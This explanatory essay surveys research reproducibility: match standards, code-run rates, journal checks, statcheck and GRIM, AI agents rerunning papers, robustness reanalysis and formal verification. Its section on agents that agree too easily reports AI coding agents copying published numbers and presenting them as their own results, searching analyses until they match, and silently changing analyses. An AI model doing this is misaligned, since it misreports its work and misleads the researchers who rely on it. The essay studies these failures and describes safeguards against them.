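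Six is a small number for a large journal. The format also has a running cost that ordinary articles don't, because somebody has to keep the servers, the conversion software and many old environments working for as long as people read the articles. If the journal or its technology partner stops paying for this, readers are left with an ordinary web page. Authors can protect themselves by depositing the source document and its container in an archive.

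### What counts as a match

People who rerun papers often don't clearly define success. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers from large reproducibility projects and found a clear definition of reproducibility in only 23. The three common standards are identical output, agreement within a stated tolerance, and the same conclusion.

The choice of standard can change the verdict a great deal. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams try to reproduce one published study of immigration and support for social policy. Some teams received the original code and others only a description of the methods:

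| Standard | Teams with the code | Teams without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and same side of the significance threshold | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Within 1% of the published value | 76.9% | 48.1% |

Rounding alone can cause a mismatch. R rounds 0.125 to 0.12 because it rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit, while Stata, a commercial statistics program, rounds 0.125 up to 0.13.

Suppose a paper reports a regression coefficient of 0.248 with a standard error of 0.100. Its code fills in missing survey answers with random draws and does not set a seed. A rerun gives 0.246. The table applies four rules to this result and to two others that also shift by 0.002. Miske and colleagues used the 15% rule for approximate reproduction, and it also allows the *p*-value to change by up to 0.05.

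| Published | Rerun | Standard error | Change | Identical | Within 1% | Within 15% | Same sign and significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.100 | 0.8% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.100 | 1.02% | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 25% | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, the *p*-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051, crossing the usual threshold of 0.05. This counts as a failure under a rule based on significance, although hardly anything has changed. In the third row, the effect is still highly significant but a quarter smaller, which could matter a lot to someone who wants to use the estimate. A report that a paper "reproduced" should therefore state the rule, and whoever does the rerun should choose it beforehand.

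Authors can find a sensible tolerance by running their analysis with, say, 50 different seeds. If a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.001 across those runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √2, or about 0.0014, so a shift of 0.002 is normal. In an analysis with no random step, the same shift needs an explanation. It usually means that the data, code or software differs from what the authors used, which may change other results by more.

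### How often shared code runs

Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 2,109 sets of research materials with 9,078 R files from Harvard's Dataverse archive. They ran the files under three versions of R, first as deposited and then after a program had repaired common problems such as broken file paths and missing packages. About half of the files hit the time limit. Of the rest, 25% finished as deposited and 40% finished after the repairs.

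In that study, 60% of files still failed after the repairs. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as 56%, and *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records, repeats the mistake. In the study's table of results, 56% is the share of files that succeeded, counting the better of the two runs for each file.

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks and tried to rerun the 15,817 that used Python and came with a list of required packages. Those packages installed successfully for 10,388 notebooks. Only 1,203 of these ran to the end, and 879 of those (about 73%) gave the same results as the original. Most failures were due to missing packages, despite the lists.

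Newer studies have not found much improvement:

| Study | Code | Ran without error | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues | R files in Dataverse, 2010–2020 | 25%, or 40% after repairs | Packages, file paths, missing files |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 biomedical notebooks | 11.6% | Missing packages |
| Saju and colleagues | 460 R scripts, mostly social science and psychology | 25.9% | Missing packages (26.1% of failures), file paths (19.1%), missing objects or functions (18.2%) |
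| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 notebooks from 2024 papers in *Nature* | 2 of 19 | Missing data |

Saju and colleagues gave the code a better chance of running than it would normally have. Their software worked out which packages each project needed and built a container for it, because 98.8% of the projects had no file describing the environment. The software may have caused some of the failures, since it can miss a package that the code loads in an unusual way.

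Automated reruns understate what a person could achieve, because a person can correct a file path in seconds. But when Kashiwa and colleagues reran 19 notebooks by hand, spending up to an hour on each one's errors, 15 still clearly failed. In 11 of those 15, the necessary data were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper's data statement, which debugging can't fix. Two others, outside the 15, might have worked with more time. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 1% to 33%. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* reports that researchers in computational physics spent up to 40 hours on each of seven articles and had only partial success with every one.

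AI agents that rerun papers face the same obstacles. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists missing data, hard-coded file paths and scripts that need Stata among the causes of failure. An agent can rewrite a path or install a package, but it can't recover a dataset that nobody deposited.

### Checks before publication

Authors have the strongest incentive to fix their code while a journal can still refuse to publish the paper. Early checks by journals showed that many papers needed fixing. The *American Journal of Political Science* began checking accepted papers in 2014, and Breznau and colleagues report that none of the first 15 reproduced with the materials provided. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* reviewed 24 papers and found that four ran easily and 58% gave results that differed from those reported.

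The American Economic Association runs the largest programme of this kind described here. Its journals have required authors to post data and code since 2005, according to slides from the University of Mannheim (2023), and since 2018 a data editor, Lars Vilhuber, has overseen reruns before publication. The AEA Data Editor reports about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports so far, or 1.6 reports per manuscript, so many authors have to revise their materials at least once. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. This is cheap and tests the instructions well, because students can't fill in missing steps from knowledge of the field. Even so, the programme's budget is likely to shrink.

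There is some evidence that such policies work. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), independent teams examined 110 articles from journals that require data and code. Most of these journals also have a data editor. The teams reproduced 85% of the results, after fixing file paths and missing packages where necessary. The researchers warn that this may be an upper bound, since their selection favoured studies with public data. The share of articles with replication materials in these journals rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year. Since 15% of the results did not reproduce even in these journals, a journal's policy is not proof that a particular paper's results can be reproduced.

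CODECHECK offers a similar service to any researcher. In *CODECHECK*, Eglen and Nüst (2026) describe how a checker runs the authors' code on their data. If the results don't match, the checker tells the authors where the code broke, and they fix it and try again. Once the results match, the checker writes a report and helps the authors publish it with the paper, data and code. The authors receive a certificate with its own permanent identifier. Authors without a journal to arrange a check can join an exchange, described in ZBW's *Codecheck*, where they check somebody else's code and have their own checked in return.

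The University of Münster's project description says CODECHECK checks only that code runs, not that it is correct. It calls a guarantee that the code will run forever "simply infeasible", so each certificate is dated. CODECHECK therefore avoids the upkeep that makes executable articles expensive, but a reader in ten years may have a certificate for code that no longer runs. Nüst and Eglen demonstrated the system on 25 publications. F1000's *CODECHECK* (2021) says that growing much beyond that will require more volunteers, an editor to coordinate them and computing power for demanding jobs.

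### Restricted data and expensive computation

When privacy laws or contracts prevent authors from publishing their data, the American Economic Association requires them to publish all their code, explain how an independent researcher can apply for the data and what access costs, and preserve the data for at least five years. It generally doesn't accept a promise to provide data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets the data. Authors must also state whether they can give a private copy to the data editor or an outside replicator.

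A private check like this matters more than an ordinary one, because most readers will never be able to repeat it. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) recommends giving reviewers access for the same reason, and mentions synthetic data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, as an alternative. With synthetic data, anyone can read the code and confirm that it runs, but they can't check the published numbers. OpenSAFELY combines the two approaches. Researchers write and test their code on dummy records, and the platform then runs it on real patients' records that the researchers never see. An outsider with permission can submit the same code again.

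If a simulation takes too long to rerun in full, say three weeks on a cluster, the authors can deposit its output along with the code. A checker can then regenerate the tables and figures in minutes, which verifies everything after the simulation but not the simulation itself. The authors can also provide a small version that runs in an hour. If it works, the checker knows that the code runs from start to finish, but not that the full run gave the published numbers. Providing both is better than providing only one, and the checker can also repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the full run. The README should give the running time and memory for each part. *From Guidelines to Practice* describes one failure that happened only because the code needed more memory than Binder allowed, although the code and documentation were fine.

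### Code that runs perfectly and is wrong

Suppose that a survey records employment as 1 for people with a job, 2 for people without one and 9 for people who didn't answer. An analyst writes:

```r
employed <- ifelse(status == 1, 1, 0)
```

This line counts everyone who didn't answer the job question as having no job. Suppose 600 people have a job and 50% of them support some policy, 300 have no job and 70% support it, and 100 didn't answer and 50% support it. The correct difference between people without and with a job is 20 percentage points. The code puts 400 people in the group without a job, and 210 + 50 = 260 of them, or 65%, support the policy, so the reported difference is 15 points. The code runs without an error message, and every rerun in any container gives the same 15 points.

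Such mistakes are common. In Breznau and colleagues' experiment, some teams turned missing answers into zeros in this way, while others swapped survey years or included the wrong countries. The researchers counted 29 clear mistakes in the work of 24 teams. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the study of 110 articles, reports coding errors in about 25% of them, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages. Since more than 85% of the results reproduced, some of the faulty code almost certainly reproduced the published numbers.

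Rerunning the code also won't reveal bad data. If a sensor was faulty or someone made up some of the rows, the code will return the same wrong answer.

Somebody has to read the code and examine the data to find these problems, and both are much more practical when a paper reruns easily. A reader who suspects the line above can change it, run one command and see the difference become 20 points. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper that was published with a notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to reproduce the computations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

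## How to reanalyse published results automatically

The easiest way to check an empirical paper is to have a program test whether its published numbers are consistent with each other. This requires neither the paper's data nor its code. Rerunning the code takes more work, and analysing the data in other ways takes even more. AI agents have recently become good at rerunning code, though some report a published number without having computed it.

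### Checks of the text alone

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05. Here 2.0 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The *p*-value is the chance of a statistic at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the *p*-value, so a program can recompute it.

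The R program statcheck does this in four steps, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe:

1. It converts an article to plain text.
2. It searches the text for test results in the standard format.
3. It recomputes each *p*-value.
4. It compares the two *p*-values and marks any mismatch as an inconsistency. If the mismatch also moves the result across the 0.05 threshold, it is a gross inconsistency.

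The comparison allows for rounding. In the example above, the recomputed *p*-value is .055, which seems to contradict *p* < .05. But a *t* of 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, for which *p* is .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and found readable tests in 16,695 of them. Half of those articles had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which suggests that some of these errors are not random.

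Statcheck read only 67.5% of the results in 49 articles that people had checked by hand, because it skips most tables and any result with an extra number in the middle. It also raises false alarms when authors correct their *p*-values. Some corrections lower the degrees of freedom, which raises *p*, but authors customarily report the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected *p*-value. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, points out that statcheck then flags a paper thatCORRECTLY applied such a correction and passes one that left out a necessary correction. In two of Schmidt's own papers, which routinely use such corrections, statcheck flagged 35 results, of which only five were real mistakes.

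Published estimates of the share of inconsistencies that statcheck catches differ, apparently because of the tests it could not read. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), a study by the program's developers, puts the share between 85.3% and 100%, depending on the settings. Schmidt used the same study's data and got 51.8%. Of 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19 and could not read 435. Schmidt estimates that it missed 27 inconsistent results, which means it caught 29 of 56. But if 5% of the unreadable tests were inconsistent, the same rate as among the rest, they account for about 22 of the 27. Without those, statcheck caught 29 of 34, or 85.3%.

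Only 29 of statcheck's 48 flags (60.4%) were right, even though it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent results it read. Inconsistent results are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many of the flags. Somebody should therefore check each flag before accusing anyone, and the program is most useful to authors when they run it on their own manuscripts. Journals can also run it on submissions. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar ones that did not, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it.

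The GRIM test checks means instead of *p*-values. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 28 people who answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 5.19. The answers are whole numbers, so their total is too. A total of 145 gives a mean that rounds to 5.18, and a total of 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21, so no set of answers could produce the reported mean.

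The test multiplies the mean by the number of people (5.19 × 28 = 145.32), rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by 28 and checks whether the result matches the original mean to two decimal places. With means reported to two decimal places, the test works only for fewer than 100 people, and it catches fewer errors as the number approaches 100. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a randomly mistyped mean has a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, but a paper with six mistyped means would still have an 82% chance of at least one failure.

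Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and got it, or enough information about it, for nine. All nine had reporting errors, often a wrong sample size. In one case, a spreadsheet formula had included the mean and standard deviation of one group as if they were data from another.

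They also had a false alarm, because they had mistaken an average of several questions for a single answer. If each of the 28 people had answered three questions, there would be 84 answers, and a total of 436 would give a mean of 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a similar public dispute over studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic reported impossible means, and the researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Ages can also cause false alarms, because some researchers record them in fractions of a year.

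The result of a GRIM test can also depend on rounding. The same commentary classes a mean of 5.67 from 40 patients as a borderline failure, because 227/40 is exactly 5.675 and should round up. Brown and Heathers deliberately accept such cases because software doesn't always round a final 5 up, and their rule is safer. The journal later retracted the article that reported this mean, but over concerns about its data and *p*-values. A related test, GRIMMER, covers standard deviations. The R package scrutiny applies GRIM first and then GRIMMER's own tests, according to its guide *GRIMMER*.

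Passing these tests is weak evidence that a result is right, because a wrong analysis usually produces consistent numbers. A failed GRIM test is strong evidence of a reporting error if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show what the true mean was or whether anyone acted dishonestly.

### Reruns by AI agents

An AI agent that reruns a paper goes through roughly the steps a person would:

1. It reads the README and the list of files to find the script behind the result.
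2. It installs missing packages and rewrites file paths that exist only on the author's computer.
3. It runs the script, reads the error message, changes something and tries again.
4. It finds the relevant number in the output.
5. It compares that number with the published one, or a separate program does.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests agents on the first four steps. It has 270 tasks at three levels of difficulty, drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and the README, but no container or instructions for running the code, and has to answer questions about the output. The papers come from CodeOcean, a site where authors deposit code in a working container, so every task should be possible.

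In 2024 the best agent solved 60% of tasks at the easiest level and 19% at the hardest. Scores at the hardest level in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) included 6.7% for DeepSeek R1, 26.7% for GPT-5 and 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best configuration later reached 51.1%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an agent had solved every task in a corrected version of the benchmark.

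Better models explain only part of this rise. The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, matters about as much. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the original benchmark's scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark also had faults that became visible only when agents were good enough to encounter them. Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from an existing file without running the analysis.

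In the logs, 18 of the agents' 56 failures on the corrected tasks came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity. In another 14, the agent ran out of time while trying one unsuccessful fix after another. In repeated runs, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. A person who can check only some of the reruns therefore can't rely on the agent to choose which ones.

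In a small randomized experiment on 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people finished this work in less than half the time when they used an agent. The real time saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit.

CORE-Bench's papers are unusually tidy. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* instead tests agents with 221 questions about the results of 54 papers from ordinary archives, with the titles and authors' names removed. Claude Code answered 93.4% correctly and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Both ran on models that are now well behind the best. The researchers had first run all the code by hand and kept only results that came out the same three times, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. The scores therefore measure how well agents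 run working code, not what share of the literature would reproduce.

In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), an agent receives a paper with its data and code, and scores the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The correct scores come from public reports by people who had tried to reproduce the 112 social science papers in the benchmark. At first the best agent matched the human score 21.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. After considerable engineering, another agent reached 36.6%. An agent that runs code well can still do badly at this task, because it also has to judge how much a discrepancy matters.

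*ReplicationBench* (2025) covers whole papers in astrophysics, a field that relies on archived data and computation and needs few new experiments. It splits each paper into tasks for AI agents, covering the setup, derivations, data analysis and code. Its developers reviewed the agents' attempts with experts and found many kinds of failure.

### Rebuilding the analysis without the code

Rerunning a paper's original code repeats any mistakes in it. An agent that writes its own code from the paper's description can test whether the described method gives the published numbers. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tried this on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. One model extracts the methods from the paper and blanks out every number in the results tables. An agent that never sees the paper or its code then uses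 the extracted methods and the original data to fill in the tables, and an ordinary program compares them with the published ones cell by cell.

The best agent got the sign of the coefficient right 91% of the time, and the worst 75%. Guessing "positive" every time would be right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. Even the best agents came within about 2% of the published values, on average, in only a quarter of the tables.

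The system attributes more of the discrepancies to gaps in the papers than to any other cause. For example, one paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties, and one agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, when their code was 200. A language model made these attributions, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked and were unsure about another ten.

A single automated run is not enough to judge a paper. When the researchers repeated the process with the same agent and paper, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Several runs that all miss the published value in the same way are much better evidence of a problem.

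### Reanalysing the data in other ways

Robustness reanalysis changes the analysis on purpose. The largest such project so far comes from the Institute for Replication, which organizes reruns of published social science. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* describes how its teams examined the 110 articles mentioned earlier, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 2022 and 2023. Many of the teams formed at one-day events, where each group picked a paper from a shortlist in its own subfield. The teams then made whatever changes to the analysis they thought reasonable.

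Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The median effect was 99% as large as the published one, so the typical estimate barely moved. The result depended heavily on what the team changed:

| What the team changed | Reanalyses | Still significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| How to measure the main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
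| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Which observations to include | 966 | 64% |
| How to measure the outcome | 96 | 45% |
| The data, for example a newer wave of a survey | 370 | 87% |

More experienced teams found the results less robust. The researchers think that experience helps people spot fragile results, in which case 72% is too high. But experienced teams may also have made harsher changes, and it's unclear from the data which explanation is right. Only three articles lost all their significant results.

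In SCORE's robustness project, analysts chose their own analysis instead of modifying the original one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports on 457 analysts who carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 claims. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. If each analyst had had a 74% chance of agreeing, whatever the claim, all the analysts would have agreed on at most 22 claims, since each claim had at least five analysts. Some claims therefore hold up under almost any sensible analysis, while others depend on a few choices. Experiments held up better than observational studies, which usually leave analysts more choices. Analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference, whereas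 experience did in the Institute for Replication's project.

### Why the rates differ

The headline figures are easy to confuse, because several of them are close together:

| Check | Project | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | SCORE | Every statistic matches exactly | 53.6% of papers |
| Reproduction | SCORE | Every statistic is within 15%, and *p*-values within 0.05 | 73.5% of papers |
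| Reproduction | Institute for Replication | The published results come back | 85% |
| Robustness | Institute for Replication | Still significant in the same direction | 72% of significant estimates |
| Robustness | SCORE | Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 34% of reanalyses |
| Robustness | SCORE | Same conclusion | 74% of reanalyses |
| Replication | SCORE | Significant in the original pattern | 55.1% of claims |

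Some of the differences arise because the projects checked different kinds of papers. The Institute for Replication chose journals that require data and code, while SCORE's reproductions included papers for which analysts had to write the code or even rebuild the dataset. SCORE's robustness project left out studies whose data nobody could obtain and studies that failed an initial attempt at reproduction. Its 74% therefore applies to papers that had already passed this lighter check, and a random sample of papers would presumably do worse.

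The success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. In SCORE's robustness project, widening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations raised the success rate from 34% to 57%. For replication, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applies thirteen measures of success, which give rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The rates would differ even if the papers and definitions were the same, because the checks catch different problems. For example, only new data can expose a chance result.

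New data also tend to give smaller effects, because studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to reach significance, and SCORE attempted to replicate only positive results. Power is the chance of a significant result if the true effect is as large as originally reported, and the median power of SCORE's replications was 99.6%. If the true effect is half that size, a replication with this power succeeds only about 64% of the time. A failed replication may therefore mean that the effect is real but smaller than reported.

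The 87% for new data in the Institute for Replication's project is compatible with SCORE's findings. The Institute's teams mostly looked at non-experimental studies and chose when to add data and which data to add, whereas SCORE's replicators planned each study in advance and had the plan reviewed.

### Agents that agree too easily

The easiest way for an agent to match a published number is to copy it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* includes ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are missing, where the right answer is that nobody can reproduce the result. The agents tried each task three times under three conditions:

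| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| The available materials | 100% | 100% |
| The materials and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The materials, the paper and a request to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents had the paper, they often took a number from it and presented it as their own result. Access to the paper was the reason Claude Code dropped from 100% to 70%, though the researchers blame the request. The runs with the request also included the paper, and compared with the paper alone, adding the request made Claude Code slightly better, by two attempts out of 30, and Codex much worse.

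The request was for agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's. This can produce a subtler kind of false agreement. Suppose the code gives an effect of 0.12 with *p* = .08, and the paper reports 0.18 with *p* = .03. An agent can drop a control variable, exclude some outliers or group the standard errors differently until it gets 0.18. If each alternative had a 10% chance of landing close enough, and the alternatives were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one match 88% of the time. Real alternatives overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a match found this way is still poor evidence. People can also search for an analysis that makes a result disappear, which the Institute for Replication warns its teams against.

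An agent can also change the analysis by accident, since its job includes repairing code and a repair can easily alter what the code does. If a script crashes on missing values, deleting the rows that contain them makes it run, but may also change the sample. The agent may then state in its final report only that the code now works.

Success rates don't show these problems. Asking Codex to match the paper raised its overall score from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1%, largely because it gave up less often. Someone choosing a prompt by that score alone would have picked the one that made Codex worst at admitting failure.

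### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to hide the published results from the agent. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the results often copied them. But hiding the whole paper can leave an agent unable to produce an answer. Codex failed to produce one for 27.0% of papers when it wasn't given the text and 5.6% when it was, presumably because the text explains what the files are for. A good compromise is to give the agent a description of the methods with the numbers removed.

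It also helps to hide the paper's title and authors from the agent. On the social science tasks in CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see this information. When they couldn't, they scored 88.9% and 76.5% respectively, which suggests that it had helped them find or remember some of the answers. Deleting old output files helps too, because they often contain the answers.

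Somebody then has to check what the agent did. Kohler and colleagues use two audits. In the first, they search the log for forbidden files and websites, and a model rates each run for violations. In the second, they look for results that the agent typed into its code instead of computing. These audits were necessary partly because the original paper and code stayed on the same machine, and the agent was only told not to open them. Removing the paper and code from the machine is safer.

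Saving the original code and comparing it line by line with the agent's version can catch changes to the analysis. New file paths and package versions are usually harmless, but a person should review any change to the variables, the sample or the model. If the agent tries other analyses, it should report all of them, and a separate program should compare the agent's results with the published result.

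None of this shows whether the agent would notice a real discrepancy. Planting errors does:

1. Take a paper whose code is known to reproduce its results.
2. Change something that matters, such as the coding of a variable or a tenth of the data.
3. Run the altered version to find the new correct answer.
4. Give the agent the altered files, and in some runs the paper as well.
5. Mix in unaltered papers, so that an agent can't succeed by always reporting a problem.

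An agent that works correctly returns the new number. If it returns the published number instead, it has copied that number, undone the change or searched for an analysis that agrees with it, and the log should show which. The test needs a fair number of papers, because an agent that handles ten out of ten correctly could still fail on up to 31% of such cases, at 95% confidence. A result of 20 out of 20 rules out only failure rates above about 17%.

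## Which kinds of research can be verified

Lean can check a theorem and an AI agent can rerun a regression, but most papers also make claims that neither can settle. Four questions help to work out what a check could do for a particular claim:

1. Can somebody state the claim exactly? "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is exact. "Social media harms teenagers" is not, until somebody specifies which harm, to whom, and compared with what.
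2. Does a cheap and trustworthy check exist? Lean's kernel is one. Following patients for 20 years to see whether a drug prevents dementia is trustworthy but not cheap, and asking a language model whether an argument is convincing is cheap but not very trustworthy.
3. Is the exact statement close to what the authors mean? "Harm" could become a score on a ten-question survey, which is exact but may miss most of what readers care about.
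4. How much rests on premises about the world? A theorem about primes needs none, while a forecast of next year's inflation needs a great many.

Nobody can verify a claim without an exact statement of it and a usable check. The answers to the other two questions determine how much passing the check is worth.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate the difference with a small Lean file. It defines a particle as a positive mass *m* and a velocity *v*, defines kinetic energy as ½*mv*², and proves that this energy is never negative. Lean accepts the proof but cannot check whether ½*mv*² is the right formula, and the formula is wrong for a particle moving at close to the speed of light.

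| Field | Exact statement | Cheap, trustworthy check | Close to what the authors mean | Premises about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics, theoretical computer science | Yes | Proof assistant | Usually | None |
| Cryptography, verified software | Yes | Proof assistant | Often for software, less often for security | What attackers and hardware can do |
| Theoretical physics, chemistry, economics | After some work | Proof assistant, for the derivation | Depends on the definitions | Whether the model fits |
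| Statistical and computational studies | Yes, for the numbers | Rerun | Readers usually want more than the numbers | Sampling, measurement, causes |
| Machine learning experiments | Yes, for a fixed model and test | Rerun, unless training is expensive | A score stands in for an ability | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Laboratory and field science | Partly | Only for the analysis | Varies | Nearly everything |
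| Interpretive work | Rarely | Only for quotations, dates and the like | Rarely | Nearly everything |

### Mathematics, cryptography and software

Pure mathematics is best suited to verification because mathematicians define the objects they study. The main risk is that the formal statement differs from the printed one. Some proofs also may not be fully checkable yet because formal libraries lack the theory they need. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a Lean library covering 24 papers from the border of economics and computer science, four of them only partly formalized. Two of the four need results about computational complexity that no library had yet, and the other two need missing theory about random processes and optimization. Those gaps should close as the libraries grow.

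A cryptographic protocol can be broken even if its security proof is valid. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, a list of assumptions, and the proof itself. The proof shows that anyone who breaks the protocol in the defined way would also violate one of the assumptions, for example by factoring huge numbers quickly. A proof assistant can check that reasoning, but a real attacker may use methods that the definition doesn't cover.

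One of their examples is TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that a method of encryption used in TLS was secure, and assured users that current implementations of it were safe. The proof left out padding, the extra bytes that fill a message up to a fixed length. Two years later, other researchers used the padding to read parts of encrypted messages:

1. The attacker intercepts an encrypted message, alters it and sends it on.
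2. The recipient rejects it, either because the padding is wrong or because the padding is right and a later authenticity check fails.
3. The two rejections can take different amounts of time, so the attacker learns which one occurred.
4. Each answer reveals a little about the original message, and the attacker repeats the process.

Krawczyk's mathematics was correct, and a proof assistant would have accepted it. The designers of TLS then made the two rejections take nearly the same time, and in 2011 a new proof covered the revised protocol, assuming that attackers could not tell the rejections apart. In 2013 an attack exploited the small timing difference that remained.

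Bluetooth is an even simpler case. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with coordinates *x* and *y*, from which they compute a secret key. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. A 2009 proof treated each point as indivisible, so in the proof the six digits depended on the whole point, but in real devices they depended only on *x*. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace *y* with 0 in both messages without changing the digits. A quarter of the time, both devices then computed the key 0, which the attacker knew.

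Machine checking does not remove this problem. Researchers had published a partly automated machine-checked proof, an automated analysis and handwritten proofs for one mode of TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack on that mode that makes a client misidentify the party at the other end of its connection.

Koblitz and Menezes collect failures, so their survey can't show how often security proofs mislead. They accept that a proof is useful because it rules out whole categories of attack and lets testers concentrate on the rest. But they would rather call it an "argument", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty. That term seems right for security, where nobody can list everything an attacker might try. Software can have a more complete specification. Krippendorf and colleagues mention CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof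 of correctness. People want a compiled program to do what its source code specifies, which is close to what a formal proof can state.

### Theory in physics, chemistry and economics

Lean can check the derivations in a theoretical science paper, but not whether the paper's models describe the world. Even a perfect formalization of the Higgs stability theorem or Aumann's agreement theorem would not show that nature has two Higgs fields or that people start from the same probabilities.

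Lean work on adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface, shows how much a checked derivation adds. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, began with a model by Irving Langmuir in which molecules form a single layer. Let *S* be the concentration of empty sites on the surface, *A* that of occupied sites, and *p* the gas pressure. Molecules arrive at the rate *k*₁*pS* and leave at the rate *k*₂*A*. In equilibrium the two rates are equal, so *A* = *KpS* with *K* = *k*₁/*k*₂, and the occupied share of the surface is

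$$\frac{A}{S+A} = \frac{KpS}{S+KpS} = \frac{Kp}{1+Kp}.$$

In current Lean, the statement could read:

```lean
theorem langmuir (k₁ k₂ p S A : ℝ) (hS : S ≠ 0) (hk : k₂ ≠ 0)
    (equilibrium : k₁ * p * S = k₂ * A) :
    A / (S + A) = (k₁ / k₂) * p / (1 + (k₁ / k₂) * p)
```

The Lean proof makes every premise explicit, including that *S* and *k*₂ are not zero, which a chemist would not bother to write down. Lean would also have rejected an equation in the manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues first submitted. The equation had a wrong symbol that neither they nor the reviewers noticed, and a reader later found it online.

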